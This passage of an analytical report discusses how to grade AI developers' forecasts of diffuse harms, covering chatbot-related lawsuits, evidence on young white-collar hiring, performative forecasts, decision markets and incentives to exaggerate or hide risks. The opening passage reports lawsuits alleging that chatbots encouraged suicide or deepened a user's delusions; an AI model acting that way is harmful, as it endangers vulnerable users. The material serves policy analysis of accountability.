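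Individual cases are now reaching the courts. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, describe complaints that eight state attorneys general and five private plaintiffs filed against OpenAI in one week of October. The eight states coordinated their suits, using the same lawyers and large identical passages, so a grader shouldn't count them as eight independent findings. That week Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents plaintiffs, announced three suits, one over the death of a 15-year-old. In a case from earlier that year, covered in CBS News' *She confided in ChatGPT the night of her suicide*, a mother alleges that the chatbot's design led to her daughter's death.

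Unlike drug cases, these cases often have a transcript. If a chatbot encouraged a suicide attempt or discouraged someone from calling for help, the transcript can support a finding of causation in that case even when the relative risk across all users is well below 2. It still can't show what the person would have done without the chatbot. That is especially hard to judge when the person was already ill, as in Law360's *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm*, about a man with bipolar disorder who says ChatGPT drove him deeper into delusions. The number of lawsuits doesn't give a rate either, because conversations that prevent a suicide don't lead to lawsuits.

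Two randomised comparisons found no effect on average loneliness or emotional health, and the worrying correlations may reflect reverse causation. However, the lawsuits concern vulnerable people who used chatbots intensively, while participants in Fang and colleagues' trial averaged about five minutes a day. The trials make it unlikely that a few weeks of light use does large average harm, but they provide almost no information about severe harm to a small minority. A developer that cited them as evidence against such harm would be making a claim that the trials could not have contradicted.

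### White-collar employment

The data on jobs are much better, since governments and payroll companies already track employment. The disagreement is mainly about what would have happened without AI.

*1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) describes a November report from RAISE US and the Burning Glass Institute, a labour-market research organisation. The United States had about 31.9 million white-collar jobs, compared with the 33.4 million it would have had if growth had followed its 2005–19 path. White-collar employment had fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs. The researchers attribute the gap to reduced hiring rather than layoffs. They caution that higher interest rates and the end of a pandemic hiring boom may also have contributed. Yet the report's subtitle begins "How AI is narrowing the first rung of office careers", which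 presents AI as the known cause.

The size of the shortfall depends heavily on the trend line. Levanon's *Three Million Missing Jobs* extends the 1.9% yearly growth of 2015 to 2019 and finds a gap of about 3 million, although it may count a different set of industries. In the November estimate, changing the assumed growth rate by half a percentage point a year from the end of 2019 would move the 2026 figure by more than a million jobs. A developer and its critic could each choose a reasonable trend after the fact and reach opposite conclusions.

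Comparing more and less exposed workers avoids some of this problem. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) did this in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, using payroll records covering millions of Americans. Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the occupations most exposed to AI was 19% lower than if it had kept pace with less exposed occupations. A year earlier the gap was 15%. They found no such gap for experienced workers and no widespread job losses.

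The 19% is a difference-in-differences result. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of young workers fell by about 11% in exposed occupations and grew by about 10% in the others, which puts the exposed group 19% behind (0.89/1.10 = 0.81). Nearly half the gap comes from growth in the comparison group. If some young people who couldn't find office work took less exposed jobs, they are counted twice, as a loss in one group and a gain in the other. The gap would then overstate the number of young people out of work because of AI, even if AI had caused all the movement.

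Other data broadly support the pattern. *You're (not) Hired* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, found that employment of workers aged 22 to 24 fell by 12% in the most exposed industries over the ten quarters after ChatGPT's launch in November 2022. *Graduating Into Disruption* (Orr, Tucker and Warren, 2026) measured each college major's exposure from the jobs its graduates had held before the technology arrived, so later changes in career choices couldn't affect the measure. It reports a 5-percentage-point fall in initial employment and a 13% fall in earnings for the most exposed new graduates. *Job Finding and Unemployment in the Age of AI* (Kaymak, 2026) found that unemployment had risen more in exposed occupations because people took longer to find jobs, not because they lost them faster.

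The most serious objection is that the decline began before ChatGPT's launch. *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (Frank, Javadian Sabet and colleagues, 2026) used unemployment insurance records to show that the risk of unemployment in exposed occupations began to rise in early 2022, months before the launch. The paper also found, in about 10.6 million LinkedIn profiles, that graduates from 2021 onwards were entering exposed jobs at lower rates, and that these gaps also opened before the launch. Something else must therefore have started the decline. Revelio Labs' *AI Labor Market Tracker* (2026) notes that firms may cut hiring in anticipation of AI, which can blur before-and-after comparisons, but few employers could have anticipated ChatGPT in early 2022.

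Brynjolfsson and colleagues have a partial answer. By November 2022, they write, young workers in AI-exposed jobs had only returned to roughly their relative position from before the pandemic, and the later decline took them well below it. The gap also kept growing after interest rates had peaked, and it appears in occupations where people use AI to automate tasks but not in those where they use it to assist workers. Frank and colleagues' unemployment records can't settle the question, because new graduates who have never had a job often can't claim benefits, so the records miss many of them. Their LinkedIn analysis includes such graduates and found that those starting exposed jobs after ChatGPT's launch had lower pay and longer job searches than before, relative to others. There could have been both an earlier slowdown and a later effect of AI.

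How much each contributed is still unknown. The Census paper estimates that interest-rate shocks could explain up to a quarter of the relative decline in early-career employment. Brynjolfsson and colleagues report that the gaps they found are larger than those in national surveys and shrink after accounting for education. In the abstract of the full paper, *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, they call the results descriptive indicators rather than causal estimates.

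Some researchers find no effect of AI on the job market for recent graduates. In *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, Fairlie and Wu (2026) found no significant rise in graduates' unemployment in the summer of 2026 relative to older graduates or to young people without degrees. The result held when they also counted people who wanted a job but weren't actively looking. However, they compared 2026 with the previous four years, so any damage AI had done by 2025 would be part of the baseline. The Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026* also concludes that AI exposure doesn't appear to be driving the weak market for young graduates.

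Employers mostly report no effect either. Tabarrok (2026), in *AI and Employment*, quotes a Census survey from the winter of 2025–26 in which 95.7% of firms said AI had not changed their total employment over the past six months, 2.3% said it had increased it, and 2.0% said it had reduced it. This is good evidence against mass layoffs, but a firm that never advertised a junior post may not count that as a change. Axios' *The office job decline may solve a mystery of the 2020s economy* (2026) reports that output in the main white-collar industries kept growing while their employment fell by 1.9% from its peak. This could happen if AI were replacing workers, but also if firms had hired too many people in 2021 and later found they could manage with fewer.

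On balance, the evidence suggests a real decline since 2022 in hiring of young workers in jobs exposed to AI. AI is plausibly part of the cause, but its contribution has not been measured. None of the evidence links the decline to a particular release, because the studies measure exposure to language models in general, and employers had dozens to choose from by 2026. A forecast that one new model will eliminate 50,000 jobs is therefore almost impossible to grade, even with perfect employment data. Employment forecasts make more sense for the industry as a whole, with several developers answering the same question.

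### What to fix in advance

A gradable statement about a diffuse harm needs the same elements as any other, but four choices matter most: the indicator, the comparison group, the window and the smallest effect of interest. The smallest effect of interest is the smallest change that the developer and its critics agree would matter. Without it, readers could treat a trivial effect as important because it was statistically significant in a huge study, or take a tiny study's null result as vindicating the developer.

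Suppose a developer wants to make a claim about a new voice companion. It could write:

> We will offer the companion to a randomly chosen half of adult volunteers in January 2027 and to the rest in January 2028. After twelve months, the early group's average loneliness will be less than 0.1 points higher than the other group's on a four-point scale. An outside university will run the surveys and count everyone in their assigned group, however much they used the companion.

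The result would be the difference between the groups, with a 95% range around it. The statement holds if the whole range is below 0.1 and fails if it is all above 0.1. Otherwise the result is inconclusive and the statement gets no grade. For example, the statement would hold if the estimate were 0.02 with a range from −0.05 to 0.09, but it would get no grade if the estimate were 0.06 with a range from −0.01 to 0.13.

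Loneliness scores in Fang and colleagues' trial had a standard deviation of 0.77. With the same spread, the study would need about 930 people in each group to finish. If only 37% returned, as in the Character.AI survey, the developer would have to recruit about 2,500 per group, and the missing people could still bias the result. The university should also record how many people in the waiting group used a rival companion, since such use would make any effect look smaller. This statement would cover only loneliness, and a claim about suicide would need a separate study with millions of people.

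For employment, the answer could depend on the choice of indicator. *California AI-Unemployment Tracker (CAIT)* (Hyman, von Wachter and colleagues, 2026) uses unemployment claims to follow AI-related job losses. Those data suit a forecast about layoffs, but they would miss much of the harm if graduates are never hired. The payroll gap that Brynjolfsson and colleagues plan to update every month is a better indicator of lost hiring. A forecaster could predict that the gap for workers aged 22 to 25 will be between 20% and 26% in June 2027, measured with the same list of exposed occupations and the same comparison group. The natural baseline is another 4-point rise, to 23%. The resolution rule should name the data release that will be used to grade the forecast.

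Such a forecast could be accurate even if AI contributed nothing to the gap. A claim that AI will cause a certain number of the losses needs its own test, and the adjustments for education, interest rates and earlier trends should be written down before the data arrive. Economists who disagree about the cause could choose those adjustments together.

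## What happens when warnings change the outcome, or grading changes the warnings?

A forecast that a model will do harm can change the outcome, unlike a forecast of rain. It may persuade the developer to add a safeguard, and then the harm may never happen. Grading can also change the forecasts, because a developer that knows the scoring method can adjust them to score well.

### The forecast that nobody can check

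Suppose a developer forecasts a 30% chance that criminals will use its new model to break into a company's network within six months, or 3% if it adds a monitor that blocks suspicious requests. It releases the model with the monitor, and six months pass without a break-in. The 3% forecast gets a Brier score of 0.0009, close to the perfect score of 0. The 30% forecast gets no score because the developer never released the model without the monitor.

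The developer would have scored just as well if it had said 90% instead of 30%, and the monitor would have appeared to cut the risk thirtyfold instead of tenfold. Saying 4% would have been riskier for its score, because if the developer had used that figure to justify leaving the monitor out, the figure would have been checked against what happened. A developer can therefore exaggerate a danger it plans to prevent without hurting its score, but it risks a worse score if it understates a danger it plans to accept.

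The quiet six months are also weak evidence that the monitor worked. The probability of six quiet months was 97% if the risk was 3% and 70% if it was still 30%, a ratio of only 1.4. Critics who called the 30% forecast a false alarm would be wrong too, because the forecast was about a release that never took place.

### Forecasts that affect what they predict

If the developer publishes a single risk figure without conditions, every figure it could choose may be wrong, because its forecast can change the risk. Suppose it adds the monitor whenever it forecasts a risk of 10% or more, and the monitor cuts the risk from 30% to 3%. If it forecasts 10% or more, it adds the monitor and the risk is 3%. If it forecasts less than 10%, it leaves the monitor out and the risk is 30%.

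A forecast can prevent the outcome it predicts. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij) calls this a self-defeating prophecy and gives the example of a forecast of rising Covid-19 cases that leads to social distancing, which prevents the rise. The paper proves that a conditional forecast can still be correct if it affects the outcome only through the conditions it names. For example, "30% without the monitor, 3% with it" stays correct whether or not the developer then uses the monitor. It may stop being correct if companies read the forecast and strengthen their own defences. Sealing the forecast until the six-month forecast period ends would prevent that, but it would also deprive those companies of a useful warning.

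Computer scientists call a prediction performative if it influences what it predicts. Sometimes that influence is the purpose. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) gives the example of predicting a person's chance of having a medical condition in order to prevent it. Acting on the prediction can make it look less accurate.

 

*Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) proves that accurate prediction is always possible despite such feedback, but often undesirable. The paper treats forecasts as accurate, roughly, if statistical tests can't distinguish real outcomes from outcomes simulated using the forecasts. Over many releases, our developer could meet a simple version of this standard by forecasting just under 10% in 26% of cases and exactly 10% in the rest. Harm would then follow about 10% of the time (0.26 × 30% + 0.74 × 3%), so the forecasts would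 be calibrated. But the developer would have released about a quarter of its systems without the monitor only to make its forecasts come true.

Proper scores can also reward a forecaster for causing the event, as Chan (2022) shows in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*. If a developer believes there is a 50% chance that someone will jailbreak its model, an honest forecast has an expected Brier score of 0.25. If a well-publicised forecast of 90% attracted enough hackers to raise the chance to 90%, the expected score would improve to 0.09. Chan also constructs simple scoring rules that remove this incentive in a theoretical setting that includes audits.

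### Choosing at random

Economists and computer scientists have studied untested forecasts in decision markets, where people bet on what would happen under each option before somebody chooses one. The market cancels all bets on the rejected options. *Decision Markets With Good Incentives*, by Chen, Kash and colleagues, describes a manager who will hire one of two programmers. The market gives A a 60% chance of finishing a project on time and B an 80% chance. An expert agrees with B's figure but believes A's chance is 70%. If the expert corrects only A's figure, the manager still hires B and the expert earns nothing. The expert can profit from the correction by also pushing B's figure below 70%, so that the manager hires A.

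A safeguard can create a similar temptation. Suppose a developer believes that the chance of a jailbreak is 95% without a filter and 50% with it, and has promised to use the filter if its forecasts show a benefit. If it forecasts honestly, it uses the filter and expects a Brier score of 0.25 (lower is better). If it falsely claims that the chance with the filter is 97%, it leaves the filter out and expects a score of 0.0475 on its honest forecast of 95%. Nobody can test the 97% forecast, because the filter is never used. For risks below 50%, the safer option has the better expected score because its outcome is easier to predict.

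Chen and colleagues prove that a decision market can make honesty the uniquely best policy only if every option has some chance of selection. The score must also take those chances into account, for example by dividing each forecast's score by the probability of the option it concerns. Suppose the developer with the monitor draws lots, with a 90% chance of adding it and a 10% chance of leaving it out. Its expected penalty is

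0.9 × (S₁ / 0.9) + 0.1 × (S₂ / 0.1) = S₁ + S₂,

where S₁ and S₂ are the expected Brier scores of the forecasts with and without the monitor. The probabilities cancel out, so the developer gains nothing by influencing the choice. Exaggerating the 30% to 60% would now add 0.09 to its expected penalty.

But drawing lots would raise the chance of a break-in from 3% to 5.7%. *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023) points out that the decision maker must sometimes take an option the forecasts show to be worse. *Securities Based Decision Markets* (2021) notes that a random rule can almost always pick the best option by giving it a high probability. With a 1 in 1,000 chance of leaving the monitor out, the extra risk would be tiny, but the developer's score on that branch would be multiplied by 1,000. Chen and colleagues prove that the possible loss grows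 without limit as the chance of an option approaches zero. Even a small chance of deliberately omitting a safeguard is hard to defend for a release that could contribute to a catastrophe.

*Proxy Forecasting* suggests having experts forecast something that can be observed whichever option the decision maker chooses. The developer could forecast how many of 500 staged attacks would succeed against a closed test network, with and without the monitor. An auditor could then run both tests and score both forecasts. The weakness is that real criminals may try attacks the auditor didn't think of.

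Staged rollouts come closer to a real test when the harm is small and reversible. The developer of the file-editing assistant could remove the permission step for a random 1% of consenting customers, while backing up all their files. Suppose it had forecast 20 deletions per 100,000 sessions without the step and 4 with it. If the auditor found only 5 deletions in 100,000 sessions without the step, the developer had almost certainly exaggerated the step's value. Because both versions are in use, the grader can score both forecasts without randomizing the whole release. An ordinary rollout that starts with volunteers is less informative, because early adopters may use the product differently. Neither design suits harms to outsiders who haven't agreed to take part, or harms so rare that the small group will probably see none.

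### When underestimates cost more

A regulator may want to punish a missed danger more than a false alarm. Chan warned that doing so could encourage developers to overestimate, and a short calculation shows by how much. Suppose the penalty is 10(1 − p)² if the harm happens and p² if it doesn't. A developer that believes the probability is q expects a penalty of

10q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p²,

which is lowest when p = 10q / (1 + 9q).

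| What the developer believes | What it should report |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% |
| 2% | 17% |
| 10% | 53% |
| 50% | 91% |

A developer that believes the risk is 2% cuts its expected penalty by about 14% if it reports 17%. Readers who knew that every developer did this could work backwards from the 17% to the 2%. In practice some developers would report honestly, and readers couldn't tell which. A rule that blocked releases with a forecast risk above 10% would stop a developer that exaggerated but allow an honest one with the same risk to release.

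A grader can detect exaggeration on this scale fairly quickly if the forecasts are independent. If a developer makes 17 forecasts of 17% and no harm follows, the forecasts look too high, because accurate forecasts would produce that result only 4% of the time. For a developer that reports 1% when it believes 0.1%, the same check takes about 300 forecasts.

The better remedy is to multiply the penalty by ten for both outcomes, so that a severe harm counts more but forecasters still do best by reporting their true estimates. The regulator can then be cautious in its decisions, for example by requiring extra safeguards at a forecast risk of 1% instead of 10%. This is as difficult politically as it is technically, because the regulator has to defend the low threshold openly. A score can also be asymmetric without rewarding exaggeration. *Evaluating Probabilities* develops a family of such scores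 to measure skill more fairly in different situations, and applies one to rain forecasts from the US National Weather Service.

### How weather forecasters responded

Forecasters may overstate risks even without an official penalty. In *Verification of The Weather Channel Probability of Precipitation Forecasts*, Bickel and Kim checked 14 months of forecasts for 42 US locations and found that the channel overstated the chance of rain overall, especially from April to September. A plausible reason is that viewers mind getting caught in unexpected rain more than carrying an umbrella they don't need, though the data can't show the forecasters' motives.

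Tornado forecasters moved in the opposite direction. After the tornadoes of spring 2011, including one that struck Joplin, Missouri, the National Weather Service faced calls to reduce false alarms. Brooks and Correia found in *Long-Term Performance Metrics for National Weather Service Tornado Warnings* that performance changed abruptly in 2012. The share of tornadoes with a warning in advance fell from about 70% in 2011 to about 50% in 2013–16. The average lead time of those advance warnings fell from 18.8 minutes before 2012 to 15.6 minutes afterward. False alarms became somewhat less common.

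Brooks and Correia found no change in forecasters' ability to tell dangerous storms from harmless ones. They conclude that forecasters had begun to demand stronger evidence before issuing a warning. Forecasters also shortened the usual warning from 45 minutes to 30, which contributed to the decline. Most of the additional missed tornadoes were weak, so the loss of life may have been smaller than one would expect from the percentages.

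Results against the official targets show why a grader should look at misses and false alarms together. Bewley, Brinson and colleagues (2025), in *Independent Evaluation of the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration's National Weather Service*, report that the service met its false-alarm target in 9 of 12 years after 2011 but consistently missed its targets for detection and lead time. They couldn't establish the cause, though they cite Brooks and Correia's explanation. An AI developer under pressure to reduce false alarms could similarly improve its published false-alarm rate by raising its threshold for warnings, without understanding its models any better.

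### Saying less, or warning about everything

Developers can also protect their record by making their forecasts vaguer. The American analysts who wrote of a "serious possibility" in 1951 could hardly be proved wrong, because they had never agreed on what the phrase meant. US intelligence agencies now attach percentage ranges to their probability words, so that "unlikely" means 20% to 45%. A grader can score such a range by its midpoint, though that loses detail, or count a forecast without a number as failed. Outside reviewers can watch for a gradual decline in clarity. Simula has compared the transparency and verifiability of one Anthropic system card with those of four earlier ones and of cards from OpenAI and Google.

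A long list of warnings lets a developer claim it predicted almost any incident. Requiring a probability for each warning discourages this, because inflated probabilities worsen the developer's score. Suppose a developer lists 1,000 dangers at 5% each, and three of them happen. Its total Brier penalty is 5.2, compared with 3.0 if it had put each at 0.3%. Users still have to find the three that matter to them, so a grader could limit the developer to, for example, 20 prominent warnings and put the rest in an appendix. A real danger could end up in the appendix, so the developer should be able to add an urgent warning later, with its own date and grade.

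Developers could also respond to grading by leaving out difficult forecasts. OpenAI's September system card for Astra contained no forecasts for ChatGPT, although there is no evidence that fear of a bad grade was the reason. Requiring forecasts in set categories would make such gaps visible, and a grader could give a missing forecast the worst score. But any fixed list will become outdated, and developers may concentrate on the listed harms and neglect others. An outside body could reduce this problem by reading each draft system card and adding a few new questions before the release is graded.

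The least visible way for a developer to respond to grading is to look less hard for incidents. If it forecasts 4 deletions per 100,000 sessions and the true rate is 8, its forecast will look perfect if it detects only half of the deletions. An outside auditor could plant 100 cases in a copy of the logs and count how many the developer's system finds. If it finds 50, the auditor should roughly double the observed rate. This audit requires money, access to private data, and planted cases that resemble real ones.

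Outsiders can also catch errors in an accepted measure. Bewley and colleagues found that the National Weather Service publicly defined lead time as the gap between the warning and the tornado's arrival, but calculated it as an average over every minute the tornado was on the ground. In December 2022, forecasters warned of a tornado near Dallas seven minutes after it touched down. Its lead time was zero under the published definition, but 2.65 minutes under the official calculation. Across all tornadoes since 2017, the discrepancy made average lead time look about 12% longer. When the data are public, outsiders can also check forecasts on a very large scale. Bickel, Floehr and Kim, in *Comparing NWS PoP Forecasts to Third-Party Providers*, verified almost 13 million rain forecasts from the service and two private companies.

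Independent forecasters can also estimate the risk of the option that was not chosen. If they put the risk without the monitor far below the developer's 90%, readers have reason to doubt that figure even though no outcome will test it. Boeken and colleagues also point to a proposal by Hudson in which forecasters compete in a zero-sum game, where one gains only what another loses. Equally informed and honest forecasters would tie whichever option the decision maker chose, so none of them could gain by steering the choice. But outsiders rarely know as much about a model as its developer, and giving them enough access to compete would be expensive and could expose trade secrets.

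### Protecting honest forecasts that prove wrong

A developer's lawyers may advise it to publish no numbers. If the developer forecasts a 2% chance of a serious data leak and the leak happens, a customer's lawyer can present the forecast as proof that the developer knew of the danger. California exempts reasonable, good-faith statements from its penalty for false statements, but the exemption doesn't stop a customer from using the forecast in a private lawsuit.

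A law could provide that an incorrect forecast is not, by itself, evidence of negligence. American securities law gives somewhat similar protection to many companies' financial projections if they come with meaningful cautionary statements. Requiring such statements for risk forecasts could encourage more boilerplate, so the developer should instead have to give a dated probability, record its reasoning, and cooperate with the grader. It should lose the protection if internal documents show that its staff believed a different figure.

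The protection might deprive people harmed by a model of useful evidence, so it should cover errors in the forecast but not the decision to release. If a developer honestly forecast a 2% chance that its model would leak every customer's medical records, and could have prevented the leak with a cheap fix, a court should still be able to hold the developer responsible for releasing the model without that fix.
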